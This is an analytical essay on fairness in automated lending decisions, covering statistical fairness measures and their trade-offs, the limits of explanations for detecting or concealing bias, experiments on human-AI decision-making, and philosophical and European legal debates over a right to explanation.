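Under equal approval, a lender approves the same share of applicants from each group. Under equal opportunity, it approves the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. Under predictive parity, the same share of those who get a loan repay it in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 | |
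| Approved | 700 | 500 | |
| Approved and would repay | 650 | 450 | |
| Approval rate | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 81% | 75% | about 6 points |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 93% | 90% | about 3 points |

The network fails all three measures, but the gaps mean different things. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, so it would also have a 20-point gap in approval. The 6-point gap is harder to justify because it concerns people who would all have repaid. The 3-point gap could be due to chance in groups of this size. If it is real, it suggests an advantage for group B, because approved applicants in group B are slightly riskier on average than those in group A.

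An explanation of a single decision does not show any of these gaps. A feature attribution for a refused applicant from group B would give ethnicity a share of zero, because ethnicity is not an input to the network. The attribution is correct, but the applicant might wrongly conclude from it that the network treats both groups alike.

The other shares, or a counterfactual, would not help her either. Suppose 300 more people from group B apply, all with excellent finances, and the network approves them all. The group's approval rate rises from 50% to 62%. If all 300 would repay, the approval rate among those who would repay rises from 75% to 83%, above group A's. The refused applicant's score is still 0.74, and a debt ratio of 35% would still have got her the loan. Her explanation stays the same while the gaps between the groups change, so nobody can work out the gaps from it.

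The regulator can measure the approval gap by comparing approval rates across ethnic groups, if it knows the applicants' ethnicity, which the lender may not record. It can measure the repayment gap once borrowers have had time to repay. The gap in equal opportunity depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the regulator can only estimate it unless the lender approves some people it would normally refuse.

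### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute about such measures concerns COMPAS, an American tool for predicting re-arrest. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was an equally good sign of reoffending in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found support for both claims in the data. She also showed that the claims were connected through the groups' different reoffending rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

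These percentages are base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in each group. Chouldechova's equation ties the base rate to the measures of fairness:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

For the lender, *p* is the share of a group who would repay. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the network refuses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. The equation follows from counting the defaulters and repayers among the approved applicants in two ways, so it holds for any system that makes yes-or-no decisions.

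Suppose the lender adjusts its decisions so that, in each group, 90% of approved applicants repay and it approves 75% of those who would repay. With base rates of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the equation implies that the lender must approve 33% of the people who would default in group A but only 12.5% in group B. The lender can make any two of these rates equal across the groups, but then the third must differ.

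Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). One condition is calibration, which means that, in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay, and so on. The others are that people who would default have the same average score *x* in both groups, and people who would repay have the same average score *y*. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay, so for the lender:

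$$200x + 800y = 800$$

$$400x + 600y = 600$$

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so all three conditions can hold only if the network gives every defaulter a score of 0 and every repayer a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many other solutions.

A system can come closer to equal error rates by using a different pass mark for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a pass mark of 0.50 for everyone, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's pass mark to 0.30 raises that group's false positive rate to 26.9% and brings its false negative rate close to the first group's. But positive predictions for the second group are then right only about 54% of the time, down from 68.5%, and two people with a score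 of 0.4 get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

Philosophers disagree about which measure matters morally. Hedden argues that, of the usual statistical measures, only calibration is necessary for fairness, because without it the same score would be stronger evidence about people in one group than in another. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Long thinks fairness requires giving the same weight to the risks and harms of errors for each group. Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself.

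Hellman's view seems right about the lender's gaps too. The 300 extra applicants show that a group's error rate can improve without the network treating anyone differently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes the same point about defendants, and adds that making predictions worse for a group can sometimes lower its false positive rate. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but closing it does not guarantee that anyone is better off.

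The base rates may also be wrong. Re-arrest records depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Similarly, if the lender counted late payments as defaults in some branches but not in others, its figures for the two groups would not be comparable.

### Can explanations find bias?

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examines claims in 175 scientific articles about how explanations affect fairness, and sorts them into seven types. The vaguest is that explainability helps to achieve fairness in general. Some articles even call explainability a precondition for fairness, although a regulator can compare approval rates between groups without it. Explainability does not guarantee fairness either, because a model can be fully interpretable and still discriminate.

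The other claims are that explanations help people detect unfairness, find its sources, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, feel fairly treated, and apply their own ideas of fairness. Deck and colleagues found that researchers were very optimistic about these benefits but often unclear about which kind of explanation would help whom, and how.

Explanations are most useful for detecting discrimination when a model uses a protected attribute directly. If the lender's network did receive ethnicity and lowered scores because of it, a faithful attribution would show this. Mattioli and colleagues agree that explanations can, in principle, uncover direct discrimination, but say that explanations cannot address many other aspects of fairness, such as where the data came from and who had the power to frame the problem.

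Deck and colleagues show that a low attribution for the protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal approval rates, although some researchers have treated it as a guarantee. Approval rates can differ despite a low attribution because other inputs can contain the same information, as the lender's postcodes do. When base rates differ, a lender may have to use ethnicity to approve both groups equally often. Counting approvals is therefore a better test of equal approval rates than an attribution for ethnicity.

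### Explanations that make an unfair system look fair

A company can also use explanations to hide discrimination, a practice researchers call fairwashing. The simplest way is to give people only those of the many true counterfactuals that make the company look best, as the bank did when it told a woman about her income but not her gender. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses this method.

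The lender could also publish a simple model that imitates its network, such as the three-rule summary that leaves out postcode. The summary might agree with the network about 97% of applicants, but nearly all of the other 3% could come from the affected districts. An auditor could check for this by comparing how often the summary agrees with the network for each group. A large difference would be suspicious but not conclusive, because every simplified model disagrees with the original in some cases.

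Standard explanation methods can mislead even when a company has not chosen them for their results. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which the model may treat differently from real applicants. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an earlier demonstration of this problem. The models kept a discriminatory decision procedure and made much the same predictions, but LIME and SHAP rated the discriminatory input as unimportant.

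The person who receives an explanation has little defence against this. Deck and colleagues cite a proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that someone with only a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell that it is false. They also cite an experiment by John-Mathews showing that companies have an incentive to choose the explanations least likely to reveal unfairness, because these attract fewer complaints.

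*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that post hoc methods cannot reliably certify that a model is fair when the auditor has no access to its inner workings. This is a serious problem for an audit that relies on explanations from the company under investigation.

An explanation from the lender is still useful if it is incriminating. If the lender's attributions showed that postcode lowered scores in minority districts, the regulator would have little reason to think the lender had invented this. The regulator would learn much less if they showed no such effect, because a dishonest lender could also produce that result.

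Statistics from the lender have the same weakness. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can mislead auditors by publishing a biased sample of its decisions as proof of fairness. The regulator should therefore choose the applications itself, run them through the network the lender actually uses, and compare the results with the decisions real applicants received. It can then calculate group rates and explanations without relying on the lender's selection.

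Explanations can themselves be unfair. Suppose the lender's letters gave a false reason to 5% of the 300 people it refused in group A and to 20% of the 500 in group B. Then 15 people in group A and 100 in group B would be misled about what to change. Deck and colleagues note that measures of fair decisions do not detect such differences in the quality of explanations, or differences in how much effort each group needs to turn a refusal into an approval.

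### Finding where a gap comes from

Explanations become much more useful once the regulator knows that the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. Statistics can narrow down who is affected. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) checked COMPAS's false positive rates for every combination of race, sex and age group, and traced the high rate for Black defendants to younger ones in particular. But these statistics do not show which inputs are responsible.

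To find that out, the regulator needs an explanation of the gap, not of one decision. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe one way to calculate it. Take the values of one input, such as postcode, and shuffle them at random among all the applicants, so that they no longer contain information about anyone. Run the model again and see how much the gap shrinks:

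$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj}$$

Here *S* is the original gap, *S<sub>kj</sub>* is the gap after the *k*th shuffle of input *j*, and *K* is the number of shuffles. The result, *i<sub>j</sub>*, is the part of the gap that depends on that input. Daish and colleagues propose this for several measures of fairness, and it works equally well for approval rates. Suppose the regulator gets these results for the lender:

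| Input shuffled | Approval gap | Part of the gap that depends on it | Repayment among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | | 92% |
| Postcode | 12 points | 8 points | 91% |
| Missed payments | 11 points | 9 points | 84% |

Postcode and missed payments contribute about equally to the gap, but the lender could defend using missed payments much more easily. If it ignored them, the share of approved applicants who default would rise from 8% to 16%, whereas it would lose almost nothing by ignoring postcodes. Using postcodes therefore disadvantages people in minority districts for very little benefit, and no one could tell this from the group rates or any individual refusal.

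If income and postcode contain much of the same information, shuffling one may have little effect because the network still has the other, and both will look less important than they are. Shuffling can also create unrealistic applicants. With only four inputs, the regulator could get a similar answer by comparing people with matching finances in different districts, but with hundreds of inputs it would find few matches.

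Knowing that postcode contributes to the gap does not settle whether it is a proxy for ethnicity in the sense that matters to law or morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts:

- An input is a proxy if it correlates strongly enough with the protected attribute.
- It is a proxy if it helps to predict the outcome only because of that correlation. Postcode probably isn't one on this account, because it also reflects wealth.
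- It is a proxy if the correlation results from past injustice. Postcode then counts wherever housing discrimination helped to separate ethnic groups.
- It is a proxy if someone deliberately uses it to select people by the protected attribute.

An explanation of the network can show how it uses postcodes, but the regulator would need historical evidence to apply the third account and evidence of the lender's intentions to apply the fourth. Even using missed payments to decide who gets a loan may raise a moral problem. If past discrimination left group B with less money, more of its members will have missed payments, and refusing them loans adds to the original injustice. Hellman argues that this gives the lender a reason not to refuse them, though other reasons can outweigh it.

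### Correcting the bias

Locating the source of a gap sometimes helps developers reduce it. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes an explainable tool for loan decisions that suggested changes to the weights of a model's inputs. The changes made the model fairer by a measure of disparate impact, which compares how often different groups get a favourable result. The review concludes that explanations strongly support fairness.

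That conclusion is too broad, because developers can make a system look fairer without improving it. Some methods use LIME to find a model's reliance on a protected attribute and then drop that attribute. If the lender dropped postcodes and retrained its network, the network might instead learn to use the branch where people applied. Deck and colleagues cite a demonstration by Dimanov and others in which a model's apparent reliance on a protected attribute fell while its results became more unequal.

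Dropping a protected attribute can cause harm. Deck and colleagues give the example of using standardised tests to predict success at college. Wealthier students can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things for different groups. A model that has group membership as an input can adjust for this, while one without it may apply the majority's pattern to everyone. Developers should therefore recalculate the group rates after every repair, whatever the new explanations show.

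### Whether explanations help people decide fairly

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people correct a biased model's decisions when they can see its reasons. They used loan applications from the website Prosper and added either the applicant's gender or university, which could be a women's college. They then trained models to be biased against women or against people from women's colleges. Participants judged ten applicants with a model's advice, learned about its bias, and then judged ten more. Some participants also saw how much each input had contributed to the advice.

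Before people were told about the bias, explanations helped them notice it when the model used gender, but not when it used university as a proxy for gender. In both cases, explanations made people agree more with the biased advice, so their decisions became less fair. People who noticed the gender bias evidently did not always act on it.

For the model that used university, more people recognised that it was unfair when they were told about the bias and about the link between universities and gender. They also predicted repayment more often for the disadvantaged group. An explanation combined with only part of this information also helped. People had lacked a fact about groups, which they couldn't have learned from one applicant's attribution.

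Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations changed how fair people thought a system was, and therefore how often they followed it, but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, this effect made people 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the system when the explanation highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task, but the decisions to overrule it were no more accurate.

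Daish and colleagues report a more hopeful result from November 2026. They asked 48 Americans to decide whether to grant parole in cases based on the COMPAS data, which they had altered so that reoffending was equally common in each group. The difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 when they saw an AI system's recommendation, and 11.1 when they also saw a chart of the system's ethnic bias and how much each input contributed to it. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

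This evidence is weaker than it seems, because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. Chance produces larger differences when someone makes fewer decisions. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, close to what Daish and colleagues observed. They ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that the imbalance could account for most of the improvement.

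The recommendations and the charts were also simulated, so the experiment did not test whether people can use accurate information about a real model's bias. The idea still deserves a better test, because the charts show the size of the gap and the inputs behind it, which the participants in Goyal's experiment had needed.

### Feeling fairly treated

Perceived fairness is a person's belief that a decision, or the process behind it, was fair. Researchers often divide it into three beliefs: that one received adequate information, that the procedure was fair, and that the outcome was fair. Deck and colleagues find some evidence that explanations strengthen the first. Results for the other two are mostly inconclusive, perhaps because an explanation can make people feel better informed while revealing something they object to.

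*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* tested the separate effects of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision, using a loan scenario with 267 participants. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight affected either perception. A lender that wants applicants to see its procedure as fair might therefore achieve more by offering an appeal than by sending longer explanations.

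It is doubtful whether companies should try to increase perceived fairness at all, because people can easily be wrong about how a system treats them. In one study that Deck and colleagues cite, people judged fairness mainly by whether they got the outcome they wanted, and they tended to regard refusals as unfair whatever the explanation. In another, explanations made a system seem fairer even when the researchers had told people it was unfair. Correll and colleagues likewise found that true but irrelevant information made a racist model seem fairer.

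Deck and colleagues propose a better goal, that people regard a system as fair if and only if it is. An explanation that led applicants in the affected districts to complain about the use of their postcodes would serve this goal, even though it made them feel less fairly treated. To judge the 20-point gap in approvals unfair as well, they would also need the figures for both groups.

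## What people subject to AI decisions are owed

Suppose the lender repairs its network and the group figures no longer show an unfair gap. The applicant who scored 0.74 could still complain if the lender refused her without giving a reason or letting her reply. Good results for the group would not resolve her complaint, which is about the procedure. Buijsman cites Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that a just trial lets defendants present evidence even when the court would have reached the right verdict without it.

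A lender has an obvious reason to give a rejected loan applicant an explanation if it would help her correct a mistake or get a loan later. It is harder to say what the lender owes her when an explanation would change nothing because the lender judged her correctly, she has no way to reduce her debts and an appeal would fail.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations even when an explanation would not improve the result in their case. She starts from Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge or the rules of the court. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced to rate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain the dismissals.

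Josef K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and have some say in their rules. The refused applicant would use it to object to a proposed lending rule. Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, which would let her get her finances into shape before applying. Accountability is the ability to challenge mistakes and unfairness afterwards, which would let her get the bank to correct its error about her missed payments.

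Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a right limits what powerful people may do, in order to prevent results that nobody should have to accept. Her case for a right to explanation has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations of the rules and their application protect it better than the alternatives do.
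4. The cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject a requirement to provide them.

The first premise covers the state and also private companies that control goods people need for a fair chance in life. A lender is one such company in a society where most people must borrow to buy a home or pay for an education. The premise does not cover organisations such as chess clubs, whose members can leave if they dislike the rules.

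Vredenburgh's comparison with punishment shows why the interest does not depend on results. Most people think a state may punish someone only if that person had the chance to learn and obey the law. A thief who would have stolen anyway still had a claim to live under public laws. Similarly, the applicant could have a claim to know the lender's rules even if knowing them would not have got her the loan. The comparison more clearly supports publishing the rules than giving each applicant a personal explanation, because a state does not normally explain its laws to each citizen.

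Other philosophers reach similar conclusions from different values. According to Buijsman, Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar, he reports, argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if those who hold it can explain how they use it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they judge, and sometimes violate those duties by using automated systems. On this view, the lender may wrong the applicant by acting on a score without knowing whether it took proper account of her situation, and sending her an explanation afterwards would not undo that wrong.

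### The explanations that Vredenburgh wants

Different abilities require different information. For representation and accountability, Vredenburgh wants a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. US government agencies already provide something like this when they propose a regulation and ask the public to comment. Without the reasons, most people would not know what to say about technical questions such as whether internet providers must treat all data equally.

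For agency, Vredenburgh wants a causal explanation, which combines the rule with general facts about what produces the outcome that the rule rewards. These are facts about borrowers, such as that lower debts make repayment easier. A counterfactual about the 35% debt ratio is a different kind of explanation, because it describes what moves the network's score. Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations discourage manipulation, because they encourage people to become safer borrowers instead of just looking like them. But the applicant might cut her debt ratio to 40%, become a safer borrower and still miss the pass mark. To plan properly, she also needs to know the lender's cutoff.

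An explanation of a system's rules can help people even if it includes no details of their own cases. Vredenburgh cites an Australian system that looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would assume that she earned $1,000 every fortnight and demand back benefits for the months when she had no income. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular work could see what had probably gone wrong and challenge their debts.

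### Would something else protect people as well?

One objection to the third premise is that people who want to hold an institution to account need only evidence of wrongdoing. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. The applications included personality tests, and he got none of the jobs. He never received an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating, and his father filed a discrimination complaint.

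Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people who learned only that they had scored "red" would not know why an employer thought the test relevant, so they would not see what was wrong with using it. This is right, but a lawyer's help seems to have mattered at least as much as any missing explanation. Someone with a full account of the test but no legal knowledge might still have done nothing.

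She accepts a version of this point and argues that people should have access to free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people who received notices of "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who advises many people can also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. If fifty applicants from the same district brought their refusals to one adviser, the adviser would have reason to ask the lender about postcodes.

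Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the third premise more generally. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that people who exercise power must justify it in terms citizens can accept. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to get what matters. The lender's case suggests how all three problems could arise. If the applicant can already see and correct her file, a separate explanation may add little. Perhaps nobody can explain the whole network, and an audit of group results will detect discrimination better than letters to individuals.

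Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. Rarity alone does not settle this, because nobody knows beforehand which cases they are. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 home loan refusals contain a mistake that only an explanation would reveal. If each explanation cost the lender £2, explaining all 1,000 refusals would cost £2,000, or £100 for each mistake found. Most people would probably think that reasonable for a decision about a home. If each explanation took a data scientist a day and cost £300, the lender would spend £15,000 for each mistake found, and it could help applicants more by spending the money on checking its records.

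They also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. For example, citizens do not usually expect a personal explanation of the statistical models behind a vaccination programme. This objection is stronger against laws about AI than against Vredenburgh's argument, which applies to any unavoidable institution with opaque rules, whether it uses software or clerks.

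Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Vredenburgh responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a high-level description of the rules is enough, and that developers can get one from a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. This is the weakest part of her argument, because the three-rule summary of the lender's network is a description of this kind, and it omits the postcodes that decided the result for some applicants.

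She recognises that misleading simplifications are dangerous and proposes a way to decide when to tolerate them. When the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, institutions should not use opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules. When a decision distributes a benefit, more abstract explanations may be enough, provided that everyone competes with equally good information. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law, so her theory may imply that the lender should not use its network unless it can describe the network's rules accurately.

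### The cost to good decisions

Whether the trade-off is acceptable then depends partly on how much accuracy the lender would lose. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vredenburgh acknowledged that complex systems might find patterns that make the world fairer, and that society might have to give these up because they are too hard to explain. But she warned that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the moral importance of explanations may reproduce current practice, in which many employers don't have to explain why they fire people.

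In 2026, Cordasco and Véliz argued that informed self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation because too much accuracy would be lost. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where people cannot set the right criteria in advance and have to discover them. The conflict arises with human decision-makers, and they find a similar trade-off in AI systems.

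The best judge at a foundation that funds unusual scientific ideas may recognise promising work from a combination of signs she cannot fully describe. If every rejected scientist could demand a checkable reason, she might rely more on qualifications and past publications, which are easy to verify. The scientists would get better explanations, but the foundation would miss some of the best ideas. Anyone who might have benefited from those ideas would also have a complaint.

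The objection has less force against the refused applicant's claim. The lender knows what it is trying to predict, even if it has to learn from data which facts predict it, and readable models of financial records are often nearly as accurate as opaque ones. If a readable model were a tenth of a percentage point less accurate, the lender could hardly call that loss intolerable. Cordasco and Véliz also allow that detailed explanations may be justified on other grounds, such as legality, fairness and trust. They therefore limit what Vredenburgh's argument can establish, but they don't deny that the lender owes anyone an explanation.

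Buijsman looks for a way to keep the accuracy of opaque systems without giving up the procedural values. He notes that an institution can publish a system's purpose, how its developers turned that purpose into a technical target, and how well it performs, all without explaining its inner workings. This information would let people argue that the lender should not use the network, but it would not help the applicant challenge the reasoning behind her own refusal.

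He therefore recommends avoiding systems whose output has the same or nearly the same content as the final decision. The independent cancer screening and automatic insurance payments described earlier follow this principle. So does a system for suspected sepsis that proposes hypotheses and further tests instead of estimating the patient's risk. The doctors interpret the test results themselves and can explain the diagnosis from those results alone.

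This is a promising approach, but it depends on people reaching their own conclusions. If the lender automatically approves applications with high scores and sends the rest to its loan officer, she will know that every application on her desk scored below 0.80. Even without seeing the scores, she may look for reasons to refuse. The lender could reduce this problem by mixing in some applications that scored well and checking whether she treats them differently.

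### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

A correct counterfactual explanation doesn't show whether the rule behind it is legitimate. Two lenders with the same rule could both truthfully tell a rejected applicant that they would have approved her if her debt ratio had been 35%. One may have adopted the rule because borrowers with missed payments and heavier debts often default. The other may have adopted it to keep out people from certain districts, where debts tend to be higher.

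American credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) groups these with counterfactuals as "feature-highlighting explanations". A principal reason such as "recent missed payments" identifies a fact about the applicant, but the lender need not justify the rule that counts this fact against her.

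*Justifiability and AI* concludes that a right to a justification matters to decision subjects, rather than a right to an explanation. In one of its examples, an algorithm has placed Tom low in a queue for a kidney. LIME or SHAP might estimate how much each input contributed to his position, but he wants to know whether it is right that others should go first. To answer him, the hospital would have to discuss how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he would live afterwards compared with other patients, and which facts, such as race, should never count. If the algorithm had put 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young, healthy Black patients, an accurate account of its calculations would not make the result acceptable.

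The paper compares this with an appeal. An American appeal court generally assesses the reasons in a trial judge's written decision and does not investigate what actually motivated the judge. The paper concedes that evidence of a bribe would be an exception, and discrimination seems to be another. If a lender refuses an applicant because of her postcode, she can reasonably object that the decision was not based on good grounds, even if such grounds existed.

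The lender should therefore justify the rule it actually used, which requires some knowledge of how its system works. Vredenburgh's normative explanations both state a rule and give reasons for it. A useful letter to the applicant with a score of 0.74 might say that about 26 of every 100 past borrowers with similar scores defaulted, and that the lender loses money on a group if more than 20 do. It would add that missed payments and heavy debts accounted for most of her predicted risk. She could then reply that the missed payments were a bank's mistake, that the past borrowers had lived through a recession, or that the lender could afford a lower pass mark. The counterfactual alone would not have suggested the last two replies.

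Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, want organisations to give such information routinely. By a justification, they mean an account of the norms and values that guide the use of a system, not a plausible reason that software composes for a particular output. They propose that justifications should:

- state the values and intentions behind the system
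- include arguments from several points of view
- invite the reader to disagree
- suit the relationship between the institution and the person

They illustrate this with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One information sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that wrong ratings could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that guided the system's development. The second sheet is less useful, since an agency can publish admirable principles without following them. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency followed its principles.

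Their paper is a position paper, so it does not test whether jobseekers who received the sheets would understand their situation better or contest more of the wrong ratings. They cite a study in which people affected by a food donation system helped choose its priorities. The participants became more willing to accept decisions, including ones that sent the food to someone else. That is welcome if the priorities were fair, but greater acceptance does not establish that they were.

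### What European law secures

Before 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained a right to an explanation at all. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it contained no legally binding one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out the relevant provisions, along with the newer right in the AI Act:

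| Provision | What it gives a person |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and their expected consequences, when an organisation collects data |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The same information on request |
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | Protection, with some exceptions, from decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or comparably serious effects |
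| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Where an exception applies, a right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision |
| GDPR, Recital 71 | A mention of a right to an explanation of the decision reached, in the non-binding introduction to the law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have since strengthened the GDPR's protection. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks and other companies. If only the bank's action counted as a "decision", the agency could say Article 22 did not apply to it, while the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the company receiving it relies heavily on it. Metikoš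 (2025) says in *A Procedural Sedative* that this closed a glaring loophole.

The second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, followed in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form that would let her contest the decision. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed.

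The refused applicant could demand more than a bare score if the lender's network made the decision alone. But a letter citing the 35% debt ratio might satisfy the law without giving a reason for the rule. If the loan officer really made the decision herself, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions would not apply.

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in this respect, because it covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of an AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. It applies only to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act's duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, so an applicant can safely count on the right only from then. She arguably has it already, because Article 86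 is in a different chapter from most of those duties.

Under Article 86, a court might accept a list of the facts that counted against the applicant as the "main elements of the decision", or it might require the lender's reasons for treating those facts as relevant. The second reading would bring the article much closer to a right to a justification.

### Explanations that placate

Metikoš thinks the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment could turn explanations into a "procedural sedative", which calms people without helping them contest anything. Companies choose and write the explanations, and have an interest in avoiding blame. On Metikoš's reading, the judgment also excludes technical information such as the formula and the training data, which independent experts would need in order to check what the company says.

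Metikoš adds that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This seems too strong as a statement of the law, because the Court referred to the principles "actually applied", and an invented reason would not meet that standard. But the criticism is fair in practice, because the applicant cannot tell an invented reason from a real one, and the explanation method may have misled the lender too.

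Trade secrets are another obstacle. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal one, it can send the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Metikoš expects this to take a long time because the authorities are overworked. Even an excellent explanation would be of little use two years later to an applicant who needs to complete a house purchase next month.

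Research on procedural justice has found that people often value being heard and knowing how a decision was made, even if this has no effect on the result. A company could exploit this by sending kind, sensible letters while making its decisions no easier to change.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, call the underlying mistake the "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy. They think individual rights deserve a place, but point out that privacy law has long put an unreasonable burden on ordinary people by expecting them to enforce these rights themselves. Kolářová and Schmude are more hopeful about what people can do with information, but make a similar point by comparison with cookie notices, which led many people to give up and waive their rights. They conclude that institutions, not the people subject to their decisions, should bear the main responsibility for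 checking that the decisions are legitimate.

### Appeal, review and compensation

Vredenburgh says that an explanation of why the state withheld someone's benefits cannot help them get the decision overturned unless there is an appeals process. She adds that people make little use of an appeals process if they do not know whether they have grounds to appeal. How much explanation they need depends on the kind of appeal. If a rejected loan applicant has to prove that the lender made a mistake, she must know how it reached its decision. If a second loan officer assesses her application from scratch, without seeing the score, she only needs to present her case well.

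A fresh assessment also works when nobody can explain the network. Its main drawback is the staff time it takes. If 800 refused applicants asked for one and each assessment took an hour, the lender would need 800 hours, or about five months of one person's work. It might then be cheaper to send good explanations first, so that people with no realistic chance could decide not to appeal. The reviewer would also need the authority to approve loans and should have no incentive to defend her colleagues, so an outside body might be better.

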